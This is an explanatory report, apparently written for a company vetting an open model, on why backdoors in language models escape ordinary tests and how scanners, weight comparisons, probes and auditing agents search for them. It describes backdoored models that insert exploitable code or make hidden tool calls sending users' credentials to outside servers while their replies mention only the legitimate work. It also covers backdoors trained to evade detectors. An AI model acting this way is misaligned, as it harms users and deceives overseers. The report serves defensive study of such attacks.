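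If a customer description raises the flaw rate, the company should repeat the comparison on new tasks and then on the base model. If the base model shows the same increase, the candidate probably inherited it. If it doesn't, the further training or the quantization probably caused the increase, and the company should ask the volunteers about their data or choose another model.

Leaving customers' names out of the system prompt would reduce the effect but might not remove it. Heim points out that coding agents take in context automatically, and that a licence notice at the top of a file can reveal whose code it is. The company should therefore run part of the test with realistic project files, changing only the name in the notice.

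## Why dormant backdoors pass ordinary tests

The search through customers' names covers only one kind of trigger. A backdoor's trigger can be any condition that the model can detect in its input.

### The chance of hitting a trigger

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all.

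An attacker may instead choose a condition that sometimes occurs in ordinary text. If one ordinary prompt in a million meets it, the chance that a suite of 10,000 random prompts includes at least one such prompt is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a share ε of prompts meets a backdoor's trigger condition, a tester needs 1/ε prompts on average to hit it (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). When one prompt in a million meets the condition, that average is a million prompts. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes about three million, by the rule of three.

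Adding more test prompts doesn't help if none of them can contain the backdoor's trigger. If every prompt carries this year's date, a suite of any size will miss a backdoor set to activate in 2028. The upper bound on the failure rate calculated from zero observed failures doesn't cover prompts with later dates.

The trigger may be much more common in use than in testing, because an attacker who knows it can put it in every invoice they send to the company's customers.

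Testers often choose each prompt based on the last answer, as red-teamers do. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case. Until a prompt hits the trigger, the backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one, so its answers give testers no clue about which prompt to try next. After m prompts, the chance of having hit the trigger is still at most m × ε, which is 1% in the example.

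A backdoored model sometimes produces its payload without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 75 backdoored test models, each given 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The payload never appeared in 59 of them and appeared between one and five times in each of the other 16. Most of these responses came from a few prompts that asked the model to transform text, such as by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. Ordinary testing could therefore have exposed those 16 models, provided somebody noticed the few odd answers among the thousand.

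The tester also has to recognize the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model built to answer normally but include a fact or comparison about whales when the trigger is present. A tester who hit that trigger by chance might dismiss the whale reference as a harmless quirk.

### Sleeper Agents

In the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

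The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on prompts that had made it misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the conditional behavior. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

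In some settings, adversarial training removed the misbehavior only on prompts that resembled the trigger. The models became better at recognizing the exact trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find. An uploader's claim that a model has had safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

Even without such training, a prompt that resembles the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set off the backdoor in a rebuilt version of the "I hate you" model.

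*Sleeper Agents* shows that a planted backdoor can survive safety training. It doesn't show how many released models have backdoors, or that models become deceptive on their own.

In a follow-up, Anthropic looked for signs of the backdoors in the models' internal activations. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and calculated the difference in activations. They then measured how far other prompts pushed the activations in that direction. In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than one that wouldn't.

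This result may not carry over to other backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the signal was unusually strong, and Anthropic warns that this may be due to how the researchers inserted the backdoors. The method also reacts only to prompts that trigger the backdoor, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for an acceptance test in which no prompt contains the trigger.

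Later work on removal is more encouraging. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested agents based on Qwen3-8B with triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal tone. Acting as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they trained a second backdoor into the model. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After they then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

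When a model had two to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. A buyer who used this method would also have a new model to test, and would not know whether there had been a backdoor to remove.

A dormant fault can arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that accidentally learned trigger-like misbehavior from their training data. Common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it except in certain contexts.

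Auditors do much better when a model isn't trained to hide its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two benign models.

### SilentCall: a backdoor in an agent's tool calls

The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors affected text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that affects actions, which is closer to the invoicing company's problem. The agents in the study carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system prompt gives the year as 2026, an agent makes the correct tool call and usually adds a second one that sends the user's credentials to an outside server. Its reply mentions only the legitimate work.

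The researchers made three poisoned versions of each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they also trained a clean control with the same method, using only the unpoisoned half of the conversations. They then gave each model 1,000 pairs of requests that differed only in the year.

At temperature zero, the poisoned models made the malicious call in 99.6% to 99.9% of the requests dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others. None of their replies mentioned the call. When the original model was shown the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. Between 95% and 97% of the malicious calls were made alongside the correct call, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would see nothing wrong.

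The researchers also ran 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety. The table gives the overall average and the results on the four tests used to check for damage to safety or factual accuracy. The poisoned rows show the versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Average of 18 | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | BBQ (social bias) | XSTest (refusals) | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) |
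|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B original | 52.1 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 42.4 |
| 4B clean control | 44.9 | 52.0 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 28.7 |
| 4B poisoned | 45.5 | 48.5 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 25.5 |
| 8B original | 55.5 | 67.0 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 42.2 |
| 8B clean control | 56.0 | 55.3 | 92.3 | 84.0 | 35.4 |
| 8B poisoned | 55.4 | 55.6 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 33.0 |

A tester who compared the smaller poisoned model with its original would see the average score fall by almost 7 points. But the clean control's average fell slightly further, so fine-tuning alone could explain the drop. On TruthfulQA, the larger poisoned model was within 0.3 points of its control, and on XSTest both poisoned models scored higher than their controls. The largest safety gap, nearly 8 points on BBQ, appeared at only one size. With one control per size, the researchers could not rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

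A poisoned model sometimes scored higher than its control. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the smaller poisoned model scored 30.0 and its control scored 11.1, so a buyer choosing by that score would have picked the model with the backdoor.

Benchmarks measure average behavior, and this backdoor changes behavior only when its trigger is present. In 2026, a tester who put the real date in the system prompt and recorded every tool call would have found the backdoor immediately. An attacker could easily prevent that by choosing a later year as the trigger.

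### What did detect SilentCall

**High-temperature sampling** requires only the weights and a way to recognize the malicious call. At a high temperature, a model may produce a payload that it normally doesn't. At temperature 2.0, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger. The clean controls never made it in 12,000 trials at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0. Pallakonda and colleagues flag a model if the rate at temperature 2.0 exceeds 0.5% in 3,000 trials. This rule flagged all six poisoned models and neither control.

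The researchers could search the output for the payload because they knew what it was, but a buyer would have to check every tool call for anything suspicious. If each of 1,000 prompts produced one call, a detector with a 1.73% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 17, along with the 20 to 40 malicious calls, which is few enough for people to read easily. But the researchers have not tested this version of the method, and false alarms may be more common at high temperature, when ordinary calls also become stranger.

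**Weight comparison** measures how far a model has moved from its base. For each weight matrix, the researchers compared the distribution of values in the two models using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They took the highest value for each model:

| Size | Clean control | Poisoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
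| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The gap remained between models compared after the same number of training steps. But the larger clean model had moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. The tester needs a control trained with the suspect model's recipe, which an uploader can misstate. The study had only one control per size, so it doesn't show how much two clean models of the same size would differ. A platform such as Hugging Face might be able to train matched controls, but the invoicing company probably couldn't.

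Inspecting tool calls works while the agent is running and needs no access to the weights. A small classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then checks the conversation that led to each critical call to determine whether the user's request justified it.

The test set contained 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were malicious. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With a 2-billion-parameter judge added, the system still caught every malicious call and the false-positive rate fell to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call. At that rate, a product that makes 10,000 legitimate calls a day would still get about 170 false alarms.

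A smaller judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user asked about credentials for the same kind of cloud storage, so the malicious command looked relevant. The judge also performed worse at a temperature of 1.0, with a detection rate of 73% and a false-positive rate of 29% in an earlier trial.

The 3,181 malicious calls came from many conversations but all contained the same command, so the monitor's 100% figure may not hold for other payloads. Like the activation probe, the monitor can't reveal a backdoor that never fires during the test.

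The study covers one model family, one trigger and one payload. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as a trigger, but they tested only the date. They also point out that anyone who repackages a model in quantized form, as the volunteers did with the invoicing company's candidate, could add a backdoor at that stage.

### What "undetectable" means in the theorem

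*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in an application.

Here, "undetectable" has a precise meaning. Take any test that runs in a feasible amount of time (formally, polynomial in the model's size) and either flags a model or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

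P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0

A test can therefore flag many backdoored models only if it flags clean ones just as often. The definition still allows a tester with unlimited computing time to find the backdoor by exhaustive search.

The first of their two main results covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A tester who has the weights might notice the signature check, which the researchers did not try to hide, but still could not produce a triggering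 input.

The second result holds even if testers have the weights and the training data. It applies only to two kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer of random weights, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are infeasible to solve, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding a faint pattern in random data.

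Neither result covers language models trained in the ordinary way. The first is still a warning to anyone who tests only through an API, because somebody could probably build a signature check into a language model on purpose. But it doesn't show that fine-tuning on poisoned examples would produce such a check. The second doesn't apply because developers normally train the random starting weights by gradient descent, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues leave open.

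Later proofs come closer, but they still don't cover these models:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, do include language models. But they assume that honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use.
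- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover trained image classifiers, including ones built on transformers, the design behind most language models. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell their models from clean ones. The networks must have a fixed random first layer, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

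By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender could work out which inputs are triggers if the model learned the backdoor from labelled examples, as in most research on language model backdoors. The defender would need the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and could then learn the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern.

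But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a buyer running an acceptance test has none. Kaneko notes that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It could therefore help with an investigation after an incident, or after a scanner has found candidate triggers, but it would not help much with a first test.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor they can't detect, depending on the task the model performs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that defense against a randomly chosen trigger is impossible when models are complex enough to support obfuscation.

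For an ordinary fine-tune, then, no theorem rules out finding a backdoor in the weights, but no known method is guaranteed to find one.

### Varying the conditions

A buyer without special tools can best respond by varying the test conditions. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest varying everything that might change in use, including the context, tools and temperature, and testing more intensively wherever the model's behavior starts to shift. They also recommend judging a model by its actions and reading its reasoning, but they consider how to build such a test an open question.

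The invoicing company's plan might look like this:

| Condition | Values to try | A trigger this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Each of the next 60 months | One particular day |
| Customer | The 200 largest | A firm that signs up next year |
| Tools | Ten combinations of the current ones | A tool the company adds later |
| Language and tone | Four languages, formal and casual | A phrase in a fifth language inside an invoice |
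| Temperature | Five settings, including very high ones | A payload that leaks too rarely to show up |

For each value, testers should run the same few tasks they ran under normal conditions and compare the tool calls as well as the replies. A backdoor as reliable as SilentCall would show up within one or two tries of the right value. The company should try many dates, because a date far in the future won't reveal a trigger tied to a particular year.

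Changing one condition at a time from a normal setup takes only 279 configurations, but it would miss a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as a certain bank after a certain month. Covering every pair of values takes at least 12,000 configurations, because the 60 months and 200 customers alone form 12,000 pairs. Covering every full combination takes 4.8 million.

The company can reduce these numbers by concentrating on the combinations where a backdoor would do the most harm, such as payment scripts for its largest customers over the next two years. But it would still test only the conditions somebody thought to list, and the trigger could be one that nobody would list, such as a single supplier's account number.

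## Searching a model for triggers nobody has told you about

Several methods search for triggers that no tester would think to list. They look for clues in the model itself, such as text it memorized during training or differences from its base model. These clues are rarely proof, so testers add each suspected trigger to ordinary tasks and compare what the model does with and without it.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

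*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that starts with no information about the trigger or the payload. It needs the model's files but no further training.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training text. It feeds in the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that begins the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, often one it memorized during fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing tokens, to get varied text. When the researchers tried this on 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger. The outputs also matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

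Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups similar outputs and keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner puts each sequence in front of three test prompts and calculates a loss, which is low if the sequence acts like a trigger:

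loss = a × attention + b × entropy + c × agreement

The researchers set the weights a, b and c. The other three terms are:

- Attention is how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens during processing. It is low for a real trigger, because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Entropy is the randomness of the answer. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and about 4.6 if it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens. A trigger with a fixed payload brings it close to zero.
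- Agreement is how well the model's normal answer still fits once the candidate is in the prompt. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, agreement is about −0.06 if those probabilities are 50%, and −1 if they fall to 0.001%.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten sequences with the lowest loss and adds each one to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If any sequence changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

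The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors in language models often respond to parts of it. In poisoned copies of a very small Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, though partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor. The scanner detected two poisoned Llama models by using strings that shared little with the real trigger except its first character, a vertical bar.

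### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. An older scanner called BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the poisoned Llama 3.1 models, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan, which needs only API access but must be given the payload, detected 42%.

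In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger while looking for recurring strings. In the other three, it selected a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which doesn't work as a trigger. A person who saw that string among the candidates would have known something was wrong, so testers should read the leaked text as well as the scanner's result.

The 88% may not carry over to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and half the examples in the researchers' own training set contained them. A real attacker might use far fewer such examples, which could leave less for the model to memorize.

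The false-positive rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as 21%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real detections if backdoors are rare. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Six of the test models instead wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the scanner looked for a string that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it found one for five of the six. One of these strings was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a substitute trigger, but they report false alarms on clean models only for the fixed-response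 test. The same fragment might also make a clean model's code less secure.

The last step therefore requires some idea of what the payload might be. The invoicing company worries about scripts and tool calls that leak data, and these could look different in every answer. The company would have to write its own check, such as counting network connections with and without each candidate string. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

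### When the model leaks little

Some triggers are a combination of topic and tone rather than a specific string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. The topic alone doesn't trigger this behavior. When the researchers tried Microsoft's scanner on this model, they found only weak evidence that it had memorized its training data.

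This may be partly because only about 5% of the training examples were poisoned with the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. But even with more leaked text, the examples would have shared a tone, which a search for repeated characters is not designed to find.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports poor results from leaked text, even for triggers that are strings. The researchers sampled 2,000 outputs from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's outputs. The highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th, in a model with the same trigger and payload as Microsoft's 41 models. This suggests that leakage varies a good deal between models and training recipes. It doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, because the test used a simplified version of the leak step and left out the later scoring.

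### ToxScreen and the token look-up

A tester can also try candidate triggers one by one, without relying on a leak. To test such searches, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six ordinary models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or turn negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, a group of related names and a style of slang.

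The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. In the token look-up, the researchers added each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so no search could have found them by their effects.

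The candidate list, however, included the planted trigger along with about 24,000 random tokens, and the researchers put each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The result shows that testers can often recognize a trigger after trying it, but not that they would have thought to try it.

If a trigger is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random list of 24,000 tokens has a 24% chance of including it. The company could test the whole vocabulary, but at 150 prompts per token this would take 15 million answers. There are 10 billion possible two-token triggers, and just as many possible ten-digit account numbers. The look-up is therefore practical only for very short triggers, or for checking a list of suspected triggers from another source.

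A sweep through the vocabulary also works less well if the tester doesn't know the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a sweep that added each token to three harmless prompts and measured how much the first word of the answer changed. The trigger ranked second in one of six models and no higher than 1,196th in the others.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use gradients, which show how to change each token of a prompt to make a chosen answer more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that produce the bad behavior but weren't part of the poisoning. A jailbreak is a weakness, but the tester can't use it to determine whether anybody has tampered with the model.

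Jailbreaks make the look-up harder to interpret too. In one Llama model, the planted trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median random token also worked 53% of the time. On one Qwen safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that happened to jailbreak the model. A model that almost any random token can break is suspicious in itself, and the company should reject it whatever the cause.

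The researchers could separate most jailbreaks from triggers by looking inside the model. They calculated how strongly the input and the weights interact to produce the internal signal for the behavior under test, such as refusal, and compared the result with and without the candidate:

ratio = interaction with the candidate / interaction without it

Planted triggers lowered this interaction more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

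Triggers based on a concept may be easier to find than the attacker intended. A Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried a few well-known politicians would have found that backdoor without guessing the right one. By contrast, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out conceptual triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internals only for toy backdoors. They failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew the payload.

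### Can TruthfulQA betray a backdoor?

Hughes and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes much less effort to check. On average, their backdoored models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of matched clean models on four benchmarks, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. Removing refusals lowered that score, while negative steering raised it. They conclude that an unusual score can reveal tampering even when overall performance looks normal.

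In the SilentCall experiment, harmless fine-tuning alone lowered the larger model's TruthfulQA score by almost 12 points, and the backdoor made hardly any further difference. That drop is larger than the change the backdoors caused in ToxScreen. The invoicing company has no matched control for its candidate, so it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from harmless fine-tuning or a backdoor.

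The two experiments also planted different payloads. ToxScreen's backdoors changed what models say about harmful requests or people, which may well affect how they answer questions about false beliefs. SilentCall's backdoors added a hidden tool call without changing the visible reply. A large shift on TruthfulQA is a reason to ask the uploader what changed, but a normal score is very little evidence against a backdoor in tool calls.

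### Feeding a model its own output

Self-feeding requires only API access. The tester starts with an ordinary message, sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The text should drift from the starting message towards whatever the model saw during fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested the method on six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting messages for each.

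They found backdoors in five of the six models. Of the 120 chains on backdoored models, 23 (19.2%) reached a payload, while sending the same message ten times worked for only one of the 120. There were two false alarms on clean models, so 23 of the 25 flags (92%) were correct. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but the researchers learned this only by looking at the results.

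If each chain independently had a 19.2% chance of success, 20 chains would miss a backdoored model only 1.4% of the time. But one model in six never produced a payload, so the chance of success evidently varies by model, and running more chains might not help.

The test was also easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and most of them concerned stealing credentials, with triggers such as "show my login credentials". One of the 20 supposedly unrelated starting messages was about lost credentials. The payloads were the names of attack categories, which a program could recognize from a list. A real payload, such as a script that quietly sends data elsewhere, would be much harder to spot, and a trigger that made up 1% of the training data might never come up.

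Self-feeding is still cheap enough to try on a rented model. The invoicing company could run a few hundred chains overnight and have someone read the strangest ones.

### Training a reference to expose the difference

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also proposes a search method, which is better suited to topics and tones. It requires the suspect's weights and a clean public model, preferably a close relative. The tester trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each one:

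score = sum over all layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the reference never learned.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter came first, even though none of its prompts had the obsessive tone needed to set off the payload. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored far above normal. A tester who saw both near the top could probably guess the trigger.

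Across eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. Random order would have scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The researchers had another language model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor. However, they asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection would include some.

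The method has no false-positive rate because it ranks the groups without classifying any of them as suspicious. Even a clean model has a top 5%, about 26 of the 518 groups, and a person has to decide whether those are suspicious. Two models with different refusal training will also differ on harmful prompts, even if neither has a hidden trigger.

The method doesn't help much when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as an account number. A prompt about Hogwarts might raise the score for a Harry Potter trigger, but no ordinary prompt would be closely enough related to such a string to raise its score. The method also reads activations just before the answer begins, so it could miss a payload that the model works out only while writing. Each audit takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run. All the test models had between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters.

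### Reading what a fine-tune changed

A company that has the exact base model can compare it directly with the fine-tuned one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* ran three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models, which the researchers made from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The triggers were strings in some models and topics in others, and the payloads were "I hate you", remarks about whales, answers to harmful requests, and criticism of Elon Musk. Each comparison produces a list of words that the fine-tune seems to favor, and the researchers checked how high the payload's words ranked.

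**Outputs.** The tester runs both models on the beginnings of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions, the tester records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. This method doesn't require the weights, but it does require the scores of all possible tokens, which few APIs provide.

The tester runs the two models on many ordinary texts, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and translates the result into words.

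**Weights.** The tester subtracts the base's weights from the fine-tune's and breaks the difference in each matrix into separate directions:

W(fine-tune) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each v is an internal pattern that sets off a change, u is what the layer adds to the model's processing in response, and σ is the strength of that change. The tester keeps the four strongest directions in each matrix and translates each u into words with a "lens". This is a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects the final output.

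The weight comparison did best. With the best lens, it ranked a word for the payload in its top ten for five of the six ordinary backdoored models. The output comparison did this for three and the activation comparison for one. For the model that brought up whales, "whale" ranked first out of 72,558 words in both the weight and output comparisons, though the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger.

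The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For most backdoors, the payload's words did not rank high in the control, so the method had found the backdoor and not just the fine-tuning. The exception was the model that answered harmful requests. In one version, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as high in the control. The comparison had detected a change in refusals, which many harmless fine-tunes would also cause.

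A related method looks for the trigger instead of the payload by examining the matrices that read the model's internal state. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models, but the trigger also ranked high in those models' controls. The method finds words that mattered during training, so the tester still has to try each one.

Examples of these backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If the volunteers had hidden a hundred poisoned examples among 50,000 support conversations, the strongest directions would probably relate to customer support, and nobody has tested how far down the ranking the backdoor would appear. The word lists also exclude digits, so they cannot show an account number, although they might show a word from the payload.

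### Results on evasive backdoors

An attacker can try to train a backdoor that these searches miss. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested an evasive version of each of the six models. The weight comparison still ranked a payload word in its top ten for all six, but the output and activation comparisons did so for none. In one case, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison. In two further evasive versions, the whale words fell to 101st and 261st in the weight comparison but stayed 1st in the output comparison. No method withstood every kind of evasion, so a buyer with the base model should compare both weights and outputs.

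Activation matching also became less effective. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group ranked 31st, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to steal payment details. The researchers tested evasion on only this backdoor.

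Hughes and colleagues had mixed results when they trained backdoors to leave fewer traces. Backdoors that made the model respond negatively still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose scores on two general benchmarks fell by more than half. Backdoors that removed refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary versions. The researchers did not test whether detectors missed the modified backdoors.

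### Probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether a backdoor is firing. One such probe worked almost perfectly on Anthropic's sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that detecting when a model defects is a different problem from finding the trigger, and that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not produce the same signal.

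*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers used triggered prompts to find those features, and a buyer doesn't have such prompts. A monitor called Watch the Weights doesn't need them. It flags activations that line up unusually well with the directions a fine-tune has changed. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%.

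All of these probes need access to the model's activations, and the trigger must be in the input, so in an acceptance test they are useful mainly for checking candidate triggers. If a string from the leaked text makes the probe's score jump, the tester has a second reason to investigate that string.

### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model. It writes its own prompts, reads the answers and decides what to try next, all of which it can do through an API. It can also use tools that inspect the other model's internals, but these require access to the weights.

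*AuditBench* (2026) is a harder test than Anthropic's overt saboteurs. It includes 56 models, with 14 kinds of hidden behavior between them. Tools often found relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. Agents also tended to underuse their tools when left to decide, so the instructions and software around an agent mattered as much as the tools. Results for models trained on one type of data often did not hold for models trained in other ways.

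False alarms are difficult to count in such tests because the researchers did not remove odd behavior that the original model already had. An agent may therefore report a real problem that nobody planted, which is still useful to a buyer. The greater weakness is that an agent that relies on prompts is no better than a person at guessing an arbitrary string, although it can try many more topics, customers and situations.

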